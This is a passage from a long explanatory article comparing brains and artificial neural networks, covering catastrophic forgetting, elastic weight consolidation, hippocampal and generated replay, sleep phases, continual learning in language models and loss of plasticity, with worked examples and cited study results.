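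Brains probably do tolerate the loss of single connections better than artificial networks. Synapses are so unreliable that a brain depending on any single one would keep failing in ordinary use, so learning has to spread the work over many of them. A digital weight is always available during training, and nothing in gradient descent discourages a network from depending on it. The brain's advantage would come more from its unreliable parts than from any ability to repair itself, and this argument doesn't extend to larger losses.

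A fairer experiment would remove the same random share of connections from an animal's circuit and from a network trained on the same task, then let both keep learning. Testing both right after the removal and again after equal practice would distinguish built-in tolerance from recovery through learning.

### Machines that regrow a pattern

Some artificial systems do rebuild themselves. A neural cellular automaton is a grid of cells that all run the same small network. At each step, every cell looks at its neighbours and updates its own state:

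xᵢ(t + 1) = xᵢ(t) + f(states around cell i; θ)

Here xᵢ is a list of numbers that includes the cell's colour, and all the cells share the weights θ. No central controller directs the cells, so the pattern forms by self-organisation.

*Conditional Morphogenesis* (2025) used such a system to grow handwritten digits from a single active pixel in 64 steps. An extra input specified which digit the cells should form. When the researchers deleted half of the active pixels of a finished digit, the remaining cells restored it almost perfectly within 48 steps.

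The idea also works with physical structures. In *Smart Cellular Bricks for Decentralized Shape Classification and Damage Recovery* (2025), each cell of a three-dimensional shape learned to detect whether a neighbour was damaged, and in which of six directions. To test recovery, the researchers started from a small cluster and added cells wherever the existing ones detected damage, until the cells detected none.

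Self-organising systems do not automatically regrow damaged parts, however. Researchers trained the brick system on shapes they had deliberately damaged. *Texture Regenerating and Grafting Using Genome-Driven Neural Cellular Automata* (2026) had to adapt an earlier system's training procedure before its cells could reliably repair damaged textures. The learning is also usually centralised. Trainers run the automaton, compare the result with a target image and adjust the shared weights by backpropagation, which *On Growth and Form, and Function* (2026) describes as the most reliable method.

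These systems also have a form of redundancy that a brain's memories lack. Every cell contains the full growth rule, so any group of survivors can rebuild the pattern, although damage to the shared weights would affect every cell at once. Nearly all the cells in a living body likewise carry the same genes, but what a person has learned lies largely in particular synapses. If those synapses disappear and no other circuit holds the same memory, the surviving cells have no instructions for restoring it.

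### Engineering substitutes

Engineers use simpler methods for some of the same jobs. Normalisation does much of the work of homeostatic plasticity by keeping activity within a steady range. One common form, layer normalisation, subtracts the mean response of a layer from each unit's response and divides by the standard deviation:

yᵢ = (xᵢ − μ) / σ

Layer normalization turns responses of 1, 2 and 4 into −1.07, −0.27 and 1.34. If all three responses halve, their mean μ and standard deviation σ also halve, so the normalized values stay the same. This correction is immediate and doesn't change the weights, whereas synaptic scaling adjusts the strengths of synapses over hours or days. Layer normalization also needs the responses of the whole layer, while a nerve cell can adjust to its own activity.

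The two can even be combined with local learning. *Emergence of sparse coding, balance and decorrelation* describes a spiking model of the visual cortex whose learning rule alone would cause runaway activity. Normalising the weights and letting each cell's firing threshold adapt kept the model stable, and it continued to learn when the researchers randomly changed the average strength of its connections. But the language models in the table all use some form of normalisation and still broke, so it is not a general protection against damage.

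Dropout is a closer match for unreliable or dying parts. At each training step it switches off each unit with probability p and scales up the others to keep the average output the same. If p is 0.1, a signal carried by one unit disappears 10% of the time. If 100 units each carry a hundredth of the signal, the share that survives has a standard deviation of only √(0.1 × 0.9 / 100) = 0.03. Training therefore favours solutions that spread the signal. Developers often leave dropout out when they train large language models, and it would be worth testing whether including it prevents critical weights from forming.

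Digital systems can also use redundancy. If three copies of a stored bit each have an independent 1% chance of being wrong, a majority vote is wrong only about 0.03% of the time. Error-correcting memory gives similar protection with much less duplication. Operators can reload a damaged model from a backup, which is impossible for a brain. Extra copies of the few weights known to be critical would take up almost no memory. But identical copies only protect against faults that affect them separately, so three copies of a network all make the same mistake on the same adversarial image.

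## Do people overwrite old knowledge as artificial networks do?

Learning a new task can erase what an artificial network learned earlier, even when none of its parts fail. The same weights store many things at once, so changing them for a new task can worsen performance on an old one. People forget in a similar way. Researchers have studied for more than a century how new learning disrupts older memories, and *The Mechanisms Underlying Interference and Inhibition* notes that they long considered this effect, called retroactive interference, the major cause of memory failure. But people may forget less than networks do, and for different reasons.

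### How shared weights cause forgetting

Suppose a unit's output is the weighted sum of two inputs, and both weights start at 0. Task A requires an output of 2 when both inputs are 1, and gradient descent raises both weights to 1. Task B requires an output of 3 when the first input is 1 and the second is 0. Training on B raises the first weight to 3 and doesn't change the second, so the output for task A rises from 2 to 4. Weights of 3 and −1 would solve both tasks, and training that alternated between the tasks would find them. Training on B alone stops at 3 and 1 because it reduces only the error on B.

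For a unit like this, one training step on B changes the output for A by

Δy = η × e × (x_A · x_B)

where η is the step size, e is the error on B, and x_A · x_B is the overlap between the two sets of inputs (the sum of the products of matching inputs). If the tasks use different inputs, the overlap is zero and A is safe. In a network with several layers, the overlap between its internal responses to the two tasks has much the same effect.

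Michael McCloskey and Neal Cohen showed in 1989 how severe the damage could be with the addition experiment mentioned earlier, in which a network learned sums involving 1 and then sums involving 2. *Catastrophic forgetting in connectionist networks* (French, 1999) reports that the network got all 17 of the old sums right before the new training. It got 20% of them right within five rounds of that training, 1% after ten rounds and none by the fifteenth.

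The scoring was strict, because a single output too far from its target made the whole answer wrong. Networks that failed such tests could often relearn the old material very quickly, so some of it must have survived in the weights. French adds that later work found cases where it had not survived.

The two sets of sums don't inherently conflict, since anyone who can add will get both right. *Model architecture can transform catastrophic forgetting into positive transfer* attributes the forgetting to an unsuitable network design and proposes one meant to avoid it. Another remedy is to make the internal responses sparse, so that different inputs activate different units. French reports that this reduces forgetting, but the networks then do worse on new examples. When examples activate the same units, learning from one can improve the network's responses to others as well as damage them.

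McCloskey and Cohen used for comparison an experiment in which people learned to pair nonsense syllables with adjectives, such as "dax" with "regal", and then learned new adjectives for the same syllables. The people forgot the old pairs gradually, whereas a network trained on a similar task forgot catastrophically.

Animals may sometimes forget as abruptly as networks. French describes rats that learned to expect food after 40 seconds, then after 8 seconds, then after 40 again. They learned the 40-second delay no faster the second time, as if the 8-second training had erased it. Rats that had first learned both delays together could later switch between them quickly. However, the mixed training may also have taught them that either delay was possible.

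### Two gardens

In *Comparing continual task learning in minds and machines*, Flesch, Balaguer and colleagues (2018) gave people and networks the same two tasks. About 200 adults decided whether to plant trees in two virtual gardens. In one garden, a tree's leafiness determined whether it grew well, and in the other, the number of its branches did. The participants had to work out these rules from the results.

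Everyone had 200 training trials in each garden. One group finished all the trials in one garden before starting the other, while other groups switched every 20 trials, every two trials or at random. The final test used new trees, switched gardens at random and gave no feedback. People who had switched only once in training did better than those who had trained with random switching, by about half a standard deviation, even though the test should have favoured the random-switching group.

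Their mistakes suggest why. After training in long blocks, people mostly judged trees by their leaves in one garden and by their branches in the other. After random switching, they were more likely to use a single rule for both gardens, roughly "plant trees that have a lot of leaves and branches overall". If the trees are spread evenly over both features, that rule gives the right answer 75% of the time. It fails on trees with many leaves and few branches, or the reverse, which belong in only one garden.

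Flesch and colleagues concluded that blocked practice helps people form separate internal representations of the two tasks. It helped less when each rule combined leafiness and branches in a way that was hard to put into words. People trained in blocks still learned the boundaries more accurately, but they also made more random errors, and their test scores were no better.

A convolutional network trained on the same images learned both tasks almost perfectly when the gardens were mixed. With blocked training, its accuracy on the earlier task fell to chance after each switch. Its input showed which garden it was in, so it had the information needed to keep the tasks apart. Its early layers still reflected the pixels of the image, but its deeper layers were reorganised around whichever task came last.

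People start with some idea of how trees differ, and the researchers tested whether this protects them from forgetting. Before training, a new group of people arranged pictures of trees by similarity. Those who already arranged them by leaves and branches gained more from blocked practice with the simple rules. To give a network a similar advantage, the researchers trained a separate network, without labels or gardens, to compress each tree image into two numbers and reconstruct the image from them. The two numbers came to represent leafiness and branches. Given these numbers instead of the images, the classifier kept some of the earlier task after blocked training, though it still forgot a lot.

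The partial repair shows that learning the structure of the images can reduce forgetting in a network. But the network still learned best from mixed practice, so the repair does not explain why people did better with blocks. *Modelling continual learning in humans with Hebbian context gating* proposes two additions to explain this difference. The first makes the signal for the current garden fade slowly, so the signals for both gardens blur together when they alternate quickly. The second is a Hebbian rule, which strengthens connections between units that are active together and helps each garden activate its own set of units.

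### Similar tasks interfere more

The tree experiment suggests that people don't overwrite old knowledge the way networks do. But in *Humans and neural networks show similar patterns of transfer and interference*, Holton, Braun and colleagues (2025) varied how similar the tasks were and found much more agreement between people and networks.

The study's 305 online participants learned where six fictional plants grew on a circular planet in summer and winter. In task A, a fixed angle separated each plant's two locations. For example, the winter location might always be 120 degrees clockwise from the summer one. Task B used six new plants, and the angle stayed the same, changed by 30 degrees or changed by 180 degrees. Participants then returned to the plants from task A. They received feedback on the summer locations but not the winter ones, so the researchers could see which rule participants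 used without teaching it again.

Transfer was the change in winter accuracy between the end of task A and the start of task B. To measure interference, the researchers took the angle r between each winter answer and the correct summer location at the retest, and fitted

p(r) = π f(r; θ_B, κ) + (1 − π) f(r; θ_A, κ)

Here f is a bell-shaped curve wrapped around a circle, θ_A and θ_B are the angles of the two rules, and κ measures how closely the answers cluster. An interference score π of 0 means that a person used only rule A, and a score of 1 means that they used only rule B.

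Each participant had a matching artificial network that was trained on the plants in the same order. The networks had two layers of weights and were linear, meaning that their units added up weighted inputs and passed the total on unchanged. After a 30-degree change, the networks learned task B quickly but then applied task B's rule to the old plants as well. After a 180-degree change, they learned task B more slowly and returned to rule A without interference from task B.

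People showed the same pattern more weakly. They adapted better to a 30-degree change than to a 180-degree one, but their interference score was also higher for the 30-degree change, by 0.08 to 0.31 (95% confidence interval). The networks' scores for the two changes differed by almost 1.

The researchers traced the networks' behaviour to their hidden units, which lie between the input and the output. After a 30-degree change, the networks reused the pattern of hidden activity that they had developed for task A. After a 180-degree change, they developed a separate one. The geometry of the task helps to explain this. For two plants with the same summer location, the overlap between the outputs they require is

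(1 + cos Δ) / 2

where Δ is the difference between the rules. The overlap is 1 for identical rules, 0.93 for a 30-degree difference and 0 for a 180-degree one, because the matching summer locations and opposite winter locations cancel out. A 180-degree change is therefore a special case for these networks, and their complete protection may not extend to all dissimilar tasks.

*The effects of task similarity during representation learning* also found interference in both brains and networks when two tasks relied on similar but not identical features.

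### Lumpers and splitters

The average for people combines two groups that behaved differently. Among those who learned a new rule that differed from the old one by 30 degrees, about half used the new rule when they returned to the old plants, and the others went back to the old rule. Holton and colleagues called the first group lumpers and the second splitters.

Networks divided in the same way depending on the size of the first layer's starting weights, which the researchers drew at random with a standard deviation of either 0.001 or 2. Tiny weights lead to what is called rich learning. The hidden units hardly respond to any plant at first, so training has to build their responses, and it builds them around the rule that the plants share. Large weights lead to lazy learning, in which every plant already produces its own strong, random pattern of hidden activity and training mostly adjusts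 how the output layer uses these patterns.

These networks have 50 hidden units, and random patterns across that many units overlap very little. Their typical correlation is about 1/√50, or 0.14. By the same logic as in the two-weight example, learning about one plant barely changes the answers for the others. The low overlap protects old knowledge, but it also gives the network little basis for predicting the location of a plant it hasn't learned about.

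The table compares the two kinds of people and networks. An accuracy of 1 is perfect and guessing would average 0.5.

| Measure | Splitters | Lumpers | Networks, large starting weights | Networks, tiny starting weights |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Change in winter accuracy at the switch to task B | −0.21 | −0.06 | −0.43 | −0.17 |
| Winter accuracy for a plant whose winter location was never shown | 0.69 | 0.81 | 0.59 | 0.94 |
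| Accuracy for summer locations, which follow no rule | 0.67 | 0.60 | 0.69 | 0.65 |

The interference score averaged 0.20 for networks with large starting weights and 1.0 for those with tiny ones. Lumpers were worse than splitters at remembering the summer locations and at recalling whether a plant had appeared in the first or second half of the experiment (75.5% correct, compared with 90.2%), so they were not simply paying more attention.

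Nobody knows whether people differ from one another for the same reason as the networks do. Brains have no direct counterpart to the size of the starting weights, and Holton and colleagues did not record brain activity. *Continual task learning in natural and artificial agents* (Flesch, Saxe and Summerfield, 2023) reviews evidence that the cortex may keep information for different tasks separate. Holton and colleagues also cite a study in which mice with more separate neural activity for different tasks had less interference.

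Participants who used rule B on the old plants also may not have forgotten rule A. Nobody told them that a new task had begun or that the old one had returned, so a lumper could reasonably have decided that the seasons now worked differently for every plant, while still remembering the old rule. Asking participants to state both rules at the end would help to distinguish a changed belief from a lost memory.

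Better transfer does not always require more interference. *Disentangling and mitigating the impact of task similarity for continual learning* analysed a simple mathematical model of two tasks. Activating different units for each task improved memory but reduced transfer, while protecting the weights that mattered most to the old task improved memory without reducing transfer. Transfer and memory were both worst when the tasks had similar inputs but required different responses.

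### How far the comparison goes

The plant experiment took about 35 minutes, and its networks were far simpler than those in current AI systems. The main effects also appeared in small nonlinear networks, but it is unknown whether they hold in large ones. The networks needed 100 repetitions of each participant's training schedule, so there was much more training on task B that could overwrite what they had learned from task A.

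People also bring a lifetime of learning to such experiments, while these networks started from random weights. French cites work by McRae and Hetherington in which catastrophic forgetting disappeared when networks were first trained on samples from a highly structured subject. This result and the partial repair in the tree experiment suggest that some of the human advantage comes from what people already know. A large language model has also had a lot of training before it learns a new task, so small untrained networks may be a poor guide to how much it would forget.

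Human memories can also become easier to retrieve after a delay. *Test delay and change awareness moderate retroactive and proactive memory effects* describes two early studies of word pairs in which a second list interfered less with memory of the first after 24 or 48 hours. Some of the first list had probably been hard to retrieve rather than erased, although interference could also shrink if people forgot the comparison pairs in the meantime. An artificial network's wrong answers stay the same if it gets no further training during the delay.

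Interference can still last overnight, even for movements. *A model of human motor sequence learning explains facilitation and interference effects* describes people who practised a sequence of 16 arm movements one day and a version with two positions switched the next. The first sequence helped them learn the second, but on the third day they performed the first sequence worse than at the end of the first day, particularly where the two differed. *Catastrophic Interference in Human Motor Learning* (1995) found catastrophic interference between movement tasks under some conditions but not others. It attributes the difference to consolidation, the process by which a memory becomes more stable after learning.

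These experiments cover minutes to days, so they provide little evidence about skills that last for decades. Few people who can still ride a bicycle after years without practice have spent those years learning a conflicting skill, and an artificial network does not forget without a conflicting task either. A closer match to the network experiments would be to master a bicycle that steers left when the rider turns the handlebars right, and then go back to an ordinary one.

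## Which of the brain's ways of keeping old memories work in machines?

An artificial network can learn two tasks without losing either if it trains on both together, as one did with the two gardens. But retraining on everything takes more computation with each new task, and it is impossible if the old data are gone. Brains keep old memories without going back over every earlier experience. Researchers have copied three things that may help brains do this: synapses that resist change, a fast-learning memory that trains a slower one, and sleep.

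### Protecting important synapses

Many synapses in the cortex sit on spines, tiny bumps on a dendrite that grow as the synapse strengthens. *Overcoming catastrophic forgetting in neural networks* (Kirkpatrick, Pascanu and colleagues, 2016) describes experiments in which some spines grew when mice learned a new skill. The enlarged spines survived while the mice learned other tasks, and the mice still had the skill months later. When experimenters selectively erased these spines, the mice lost the skill.

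The erasure shows that the skill depended on those synapses, but not that their stability protected it from later learning, because destroying the synapses that store a memory would destroy the memory either way. Brains may also avoid some interference by storing tasks in different places. *A neuro-inspired computational model of life-long learning and catastrophic interference* describes work by Cichon and Gan in which two movement tasks enlarged spines on separate dendritic branches. Suppressing one type of inhibitory cell removed this separation.

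Kirkpatrick's team turned the idea of stable synapses into a method called elastic weight consolidation. When a network that has learned task A trains on task B, it minimises

L(θ) = L_B(θ) + (λ/2) Σᵢ Fᵢ(θᵢ − θ*ᵢ)²

L_B is the error on the new task, θᵢ is the current value of weight i, and θ*ᵢ is its value at the end of task A. Fᵢ is the weight's importance to task A, and λ sets the strength of the whole penalty. The penalty acts like a spring pulling each weight toward its old value, with stiffer springs for more important weights.

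Suppose two weights start at 0 and the new task pulls each towards 1, with an error of ½(θᵢ − 1)², which has a curvature of 1. If λ is 1, each weight settles at 1/(1 + Fᵢ). A weight with an importance of 9 moves only to 0.10, while one with an importance of 0.1 moves to 0.91. By the penalty's estimate, the error on the old task rises by 0.09, compared with 4.55 if both weights had moved to 1. The error on the new task still falls by 59%. A penalty that gave both weights the same average importance would hold them both at 0.18. Both tasks would do worse, with the old error rising by 0.15 and the new error falling by only 33%.

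Kirkpatrick and colleagues found a similar difference in real networks. They trained a network to recognise handwritten digits, shuffling the pixels in a different fixed order for each task. Ordinary training erased what the network had learned on earlier tasks, while penalising changes to every weight equally left it too little freedom to learn new ones. With elastic weight consolidation, the network learned many tasks in sequence with only a modest rise in errors.

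They also trained networks on ten Atari games in turn, scoring each game up to a maximum of 1, which meant play at human level or better. With ordinary training, the total score across the ten games stayed below 1, whereas networks trained with the penalty learned several games. The penalty did not work alone, because these networks also kept a store of recent experience for each game they recognised and had a few parameters specific to each game.

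How well the method works depends on how programmers calculate Fᵢ. The usual measure, the Fisher information, is the average squared gradient of the log-probability that the network gives to an answer. As a shortcut, popular software libraries add up the gradients for a batch of examples before squaring the total. If a weight has a gradient of +3 on one example and −3 on another, the average square is 9, but the square of the sum is 0, so an important weight can look unimportant.

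van de Ven (2025), in *On the Computation of the Fisher Information in Continual Learning*, tested the shortcut on CIFAR-10, split into five pairs of categories that a network learned one after another. The network classified 84.9% of images correctly with the exact calculation, 83.4% with the shortcut and 69.5% without any protection. An exact calculation from only 500 examples gave 84.6% and took no longer than the shortcut.

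The penalty also treats each weight separately, so it can miss a solution that serves both tasks. In the earlier two-weight example of forgetting, task A left both weights at 1 and task B pulled the first towards 3. If each weight has an importance of 1 for task A and λ = 1, the first weight moves to 2 and the second stays at 1. The output is then 3 instead of 2 for task A, and 2 instead of 3 for task B. Raising the first weight to 3 and lowering the second to offset it would have given the right output for both tasks.

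### Does the network know which task it faces?

In the CIFAR-10 test, the network always knew which pair of categories it had to choose from. van de Ven, Tuytelaars and Tolias (2022), in *Three types of incremental learning*, showed how much this matters. They distinguish three kinds of test:

- In task-incremental learning, the network knows which task it faces. If it learned about cats and dogs and then about cows and horses, it only has to tell cats from dogs or cows from horses.
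- In domain-incremental learning, the possible answers stay the same but the conditions change, and nobody tells the network which conditions apply. Learning to drive in different kinds of weather is an example.
- In class-incremental learning, the network has to choose among everything it has learned, so it must also tell a cat from a cow.

People routinely manage the third kind. A child who learns about cats one month and cows the next can tell a cat from a cow without being told which month's lesson applies.

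A network trained with elastic weight consolidation learned handwritten digits two at a time. It scored 99.1% when it was told which pair each digit came from, but only 20.6% when it had to choose among all ten digits. Ordinary training scored 19.9% on the ten-digit test. Both ten-digit scores are close to 20% because the networks almost always answered with one of the last two digits they had learned, which make up about a fifth of the images. In the domain-incremental version, elastic weight consolidation scored 63.0% and ordinary training scored 60.1%.

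The weights that separate 0 from 1 and those that separate 2 from 3 may survive later training. But the network never has to compare a 1 with a 2 during training, so it doesn't learn to tell them apart, and protecting old weights cannot teach it to. Smith, Kuhlmann and colleagues (*In Two Minds about Lifelong Learning*, 2026) repeated the harder test and got 19.9% with elastic weight consolidation. Larger networks did no better.

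Even the high score on the easier test is less impressive than it looks. When the test identifies the task, engineers can divide the same number of weights among several small networks and train one for each task. Learning a new task then overwrites nothing, and this approach scored 99.6%.

### A fast memory and a slow one

In 1995, James McClelland, Bruce McNaughton and Randall O'Reilly proposed that brains avoid catastrophic forgetting with two complementary learning systems. The hippocampus stores a new experience quickly, in a pattern of activity that overlaps little with others. The cortex learns slowly from many experiences, which lets it find what they have in common. The hippocampus reactivates its stored patterns, a process called replay, which gives the cortex a mixture of old and new material to learn from.

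Evidence from people and rats supports the theory. People with severe damage to the hippocampus have great difficulty forming lasting memories of new events, but often keep many of their older memories. In rats, cells that fire together while the animal explores tend to fire together again during sleep, often in short bursts called sharp-wave ripples. Rats learn a maze less well if experimenters disrupt these ripples after each training session. This suggests that replay helps establish new memories. It is weaker evidence that replay protects old memories from new learning, the effect engineers want.

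The simplest form of replay in a machine is to store some old examples and mix them into the new training data. In the two-weight example, replaying the single example from task A would lead gradient descent to the solution that the penalty missed. Unlike a penalty on each weight, replay allows any combination of weight changes and penalises only those that produce wrong answers.

Replay also lets the network compare old categories with new ones. In the 2022 comparison, the network with 100 stored images of each digit, about 1 in 60 of the training images, scored 88.8% when it had to choose among all ten digits.

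### Replaying generated examples

Brains and artificial neural networks may both be able to replay examples they generate themselves. This would be useful because brains don't store exact copies of everything the eyes receive, and engineers sometimes have to delete old data for privacy. *A neural network account of memory replay and knowledge consolidation* proposes that the brain replays new, typical members of a category, because storing thousands of separate experiences would be impractical. Such replay might help explain why infants and adults can apply what they have learned to new examples after sleep.

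van de Ven, Siegelmann and Tolias (2020), in *Brain-inspired replay for continual learning with artificial neural networks*, tested generated replay in the following way:

1. They trained a classifier on the first task and a separate generator to produce similar images.
2. Before the next task, they saved copies of both networks. The old generator produced images, and the old classifier labelled them.
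3. They trained both networks on a mixture of these images and the new ones.

On handwritten digits, networks needed surprisingly little replay to retain what they had learned. When the network had to choose among all ten digits, replaying one generated image for every 128 new ones gave better results than any method without replay. Accuracy fell only moderately when the researchers shrank the generator until it produced poor images. But a few poor images were no longer enough when they reset the network's weights before each new task, so that it had to relearn the old digits from the generated images. Keeping an ability evidently requires much less information than learning it from scratch.

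This version of replay failed on harder problems. On a series of 100 pixel orders, its accuracy dropped rapidly after about 15 tasks. It also failed on CIFAR-100, where the generated photographs were too poor. The team therefore made four changes based on the brain:

- They merged the generator into the classifier by adding feedback connections, since the hippocampus sits at the top of the same processing hierarchy as the visual cortex.
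- They let the network choose which category to replay.
- They switched off a different random set of units for each category while the network was generating.
- They replayed activity in the middle of the network instead of whole images, because brains don't seem to replay memories all the way down to the retina.

They also used an idea from machine learning, labelling each replayed example with the old network's probabilities for all categories instead of a single answer. Replaying internal activity made the largest difference. It requires the early layers to stay the same, so the researchers trained those layers on CIFAR-10 in advance and froze them. Early visual areas in adult brains also change little, but frozen layers probably make it harder for the network to learn very different kinds of images.

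The table shows the percentage of images that networks in the 2022 comparison classified correctly after learning all the tasks. They learned the digits two at a time and the CIFAR-100 photographs ten categories at a time. The early layers were frozen in all the networks that learned photographs.

| Method | Digits, task known | Digits, choose among all | Photographs, task known | Photographs, choose among all |
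|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary training, one task at a time | 84.3 | 19.9 | 61.4 | 7.7 |
| Elastic weight consolidation | 99.1 | 20.6 | 76.3 | 8.2 |
| A separate small network for each task | 99.6 | – | 76.8 | – |
| Replay of stored images | 99.0 | 88.8 | 76.4 | 37.6 |
| Replay of generated images | 99.5 | 90.4 | 71.4 | 9.7 |
| Brain-inspired replay | 99.6 | 94.4 | 79.1 | 25.8 |
| A generative model for each category | – | 93.8 | – | 46.8 |
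| Training on all tasks together | 99.7 | 98.2 | 78.8 | 49.8 |

The type of test largely determines which method looks best. When the network is given the task each photograph belongs to, elastic weight consolidation does as well as replay of stored images. When the network has to choose among all 100 categories, stored replay gets more than four times as many right as elastic weight consolidation. Brain-inspired replay matches training on all the tasks together in the easier first test, but reaches only about half the accuracy of that training in the second.

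Simply storing old images beat brain-inspired replay by about 12 points on the hardest test. The storage method had a generous allowance of 100 images per category, a fifth of the training set. But these 10,000 small images take up only about 31 megabytes uncompressed, so avoiding storage has little benefit here unless privacy rules forbid keeping them.

The best method on that test, apart from training on everything together, trains a separate generative model for each category and gives a new image the label of whichever model fits it best. Learning a new category leaves the older models unchanged. The method needs extra capacity, but its success shows that a network can compare categories it learned at different times without replaying any of them.

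### The price of remembering

Protecting weights can still help when combined with replay. In the 2020 work, van de Ven and colleagues added synaptic intelligence to brain-inspired replay. Synaptic intelligence estimates during training how much each weight contributes to learning, then resists changes to the important ones. It does no better alone than elastic weight consolidation when the network has to choose among all categories. The combination reached 34.4% accuracy on the 100 categories of photographs.

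In *Teaching AI to Remember*, Kim (2025) examined where that improvement comes from by comparing brain-inspired replay with and without internal replay, and with and without synaptic intelligence. The version with both forgot the least and had the highest final accuracy. But it had the lowest accuracy on each task immediately after learning it, while the version with neither had the highest. Synaptic intelligence may help by keeping the internal activity stable enough to replay, but it makes new tasks harder to learn.

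A score that measures only forgetting can therefore mislead. A network that falls from 40% to 32% accuracy on a task has kept 80% of its original accuracy. One that falls from 80% to 40% has kept only half but still performs better. Kim also found that the internal responses to different categories overlapped heavily and suggested that internal replay increases this overlap. But all four versions separated the categories similarly poorly, so internal replay is unlikely to be the main cause.

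### Sleep

People often remember new material better after sleeping than after the same number of hours awake. This may be partly because they learn little during sleep that could interfere with it. Sleep also plays a more active role through replay, and some engineers have built separate sleep phases into their networks.

Smith and colleagues divided a network into two halves, loosely modelled on the brain's hemispheres. Each half classifies images, recreates old ones for replay and stores a small set of real examples. The left half favours older tasks, and the right half adapts faster to new ones. After each task, the network enters a sleep phase with no new data, in which each half learns from the other's generated and stored examples, with training steps about a tenth of the usual size.

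The team tested this on Fashion-MNIST, a set of small pictures of clothing, which the network learned two categories at a time. When the network had to choose among all ten categories, sleep raised its accuracy from 74.0% to 84.9%. Training on all the categories together gave 88.9%, and brain-inspired replay gave 74.6%.

Removing the sleep phase also removed the training done in it, so the same amount of extra replay during the waking phase might have helped just as much. The advantage of sleep also shrank to less than 1% when the network stored more real examples, so most of the benefit may come from making better use of a small store. The main comparison doesn't include plain replay of stored images, the natural baseline for a network that stores some images itself.

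On CIFAR-100, the two-part network scored 29.3%, only slightly more than a brain-inspired replay network of similar size, which scored 27.9%. Small differences between papers on this test mean little. Van de Ven and colleagues had reported 25.6% for a method called learning without forgetting, but Smith's team got 10.8% using the published code and procedure.

Maxim Bazhenov's group at the University of California, San Diego, has studied a more literal kind of sleep. After a network learns a new task, it receives random input instead of stored examples of old tasks. A local rule strengthens a connection when the units at both ends are active, and weakens it when only the receiving unit is. If the weights still contain traces of an old task, the random input can reactivate those traces, and the rule can then strengthen them. In the group's experiments, this restored some of the lost performance,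 though training on all the tasks together still worked better.

The group has also reported that sleep can make networks better at recognising noisy, blurred and adversarially altered images. Noise and blur are fairly easy to test, but better results on adversarial images could come from gradient masking. Suppose a network scores "cat" 3 points above "dog", which makes it about 95% confident. If sleep multiplied all its scores by ten, the network would still give the same answer to every image, but an ordinary attack would have almost no gradient to follow. Checking the adversarial result therefore requires an adaptive attack on the network after sleep and a comparison with adversarial training.

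### Consolidation as useful forgetting

In *Why the Brain Consolidates*, Fountas, Oomerjee and colleagues (2026) propose that consolidation not only preserves memories but also helps the cortex generalise, by discarding details that predict nothing useful. Someone who remembers a restaurant needs to know whether the food was good, but rarely how the room was lit. The hippocampus may keep some of the details the cortex discards.

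The theory starts from a limit on the generalisation gap Δ, the difference between a system's performance on its training examples and on new ones. Roughly,

Δ ≤ √([I(X; Z | Y) + C] / n)

X is the original experience, Z is the stored memory of it, and Y is the outcome to predict. I(X; Z | Y) is the information the memory holds about the experience once the outcome is known. C measures the complexity of the system that forms the memories, and n is the number of training examples. If C is small, cutting I(X; Z | Y) to a quarter halves the limit. A memory that stored nothing would have no gap but would be useless, so consolidation must keep nearly all the information about the outcome.

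Fountas and colleagues tested this by training a small network to refine stored representations of images repeatedly, without looking at the images again. Refinement raised accuracy and narrowed the gap on five image collections. The small network learned from labelled images that the classifier had not trained on, which may account for part of the improvement. In another simulation, replay made little difference when each representation had fewer than 64 numbers but helped when it had 256 or more. The researchers suggest that a system as large as the cortex needs time offline because it could otherwise memorise too much irrelevant detail.

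None of these simulations trained a network on a series of tasks, so they do not show that discarding detail prevents catastrophic forgetting. Discarding detail could make forgetting worse if a later task depends on something that seemed irrelevant. For example, someone who later wants to photograph the restaurant would need to know about the lighting.

### Language models

Most large language models in use in 2025 and 2026 avoid catastrophic forgetting because their weights stay fixed while people use them. New information comes from the conversation, documents a search program retrieves, or notes the system saves and rereads later. Fountas and colleagues compare retrieval to the role of the hippocampus. Adding a document cannot overwrite anything in the model's weights, but the system has to find the right document each time. Reading instructions for a skill may also be a poor substitute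 for training on it.

Forgetting becomes a problem again when developers train a finished model further. They measure it by testing older abilities, such as arithmetic or general knowledge, before and after the new training. Training on a narrow subject can lower these scores. How far they fall depends on the new data, the size of the training steps and how many weights the training changes, so no single number can summarize how much language models forget.

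Developers can reduce forgetting by using smaller training steps, training only a small set of added weights, or mixing older text into the new. The last method is simple replay, and it can require much less training than starting again. Suppose a developer trained a model on 10 trillion words and wants to add 100 billion. Retraining on everything would take 10.1 trillion words, while mixing the new words with an equal number of old ones would take 200 billion, or about 2% as many. The saving is worthwhile only if the old text in the mix covers the abilities the developer wants to keep.

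Someone who adapts another company's model may not have its training data, but they can have the model generate text before the new training begins and mix that text into the new data. This is called generated replay, and it is easier with text than with photographs because a language model already generates text. Elastic weight consolidation needs no old text once somebody has calculated the importance of each weight, but it needs a lot of memory. For a model with 8 billion weights stored in 2 bytes each, the old values and their importances would take another 32 gigabytes.

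The three kinds of test also matter for language models. A prompt usually makes clear whether the user wants a translation or a computer program, much as the easier image tests identify the task. Connecting a newly learned fact with one learned years earlier is more like telling a cat from a cow, because the model may never have seen the two together. A method that protects old weights could therefore do well on separate tests of old and new skills but fail on questions that combine old and new facts.

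There is little reason yet to expect a brain-inspired method to beat plain replay or external memory in these models. Plain replay did better than a brain-inspired method on the hardest image test that compared the two, and large developers usually still have their old training text to replay. Fountas and colleagues tested their theory on a language model, Llama-3-8B. They froze its weights and added a small network that rewrites its cache, the numbers the model stores about text it has already processed. On school-level mathematics problems, this system had a smaller gap between training and test performance than a model fine-tuned in the usual way. But a cache normally holds only the current text, so the result concerns short-term memory rather than skills that must survive months of new training.

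A direct test would give each method the same new text and the same amount of memory and computation. It would then measure how well the resulting models keep their old skills, recall the new facts and answer questions that need both.

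## Do brains stay able to learn where artificial networks stop?

A network can keep all its old skills and still fail to learn a new one. This is called loss of plasticity, and the usual methods for preventing forgetting do not fix it. To detect it, researchers train a previously trained network and a newly initialised one on the same new task. If the previously trained network does worse, its earlier training has damaged its ability to learn.

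### Thousands of tasks in a row

The damage can take a long time to appear. In *Loss of plasticity in deep continual learning*, Dohare, Hernandez-Garcia and colleagues (2024) therefore trained networks on thousands of tasks in a row. They paired ImageNet categories at random, so a network might have to tell cats from houses and then school buses from stop signs. For each pair, the network went through 1,200 training images 250 times and then classified 200 new ones. The tasks did not get harder, so a falling score meant the network was learning less well.

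Ordinary networks classified up to 88% of the test images correctly in the early tasks. By the 2,000th task, they did little better than a linear network, which has no hidden layers, and some did worse. The networks lost plasticity at every training step size the researchers tried.

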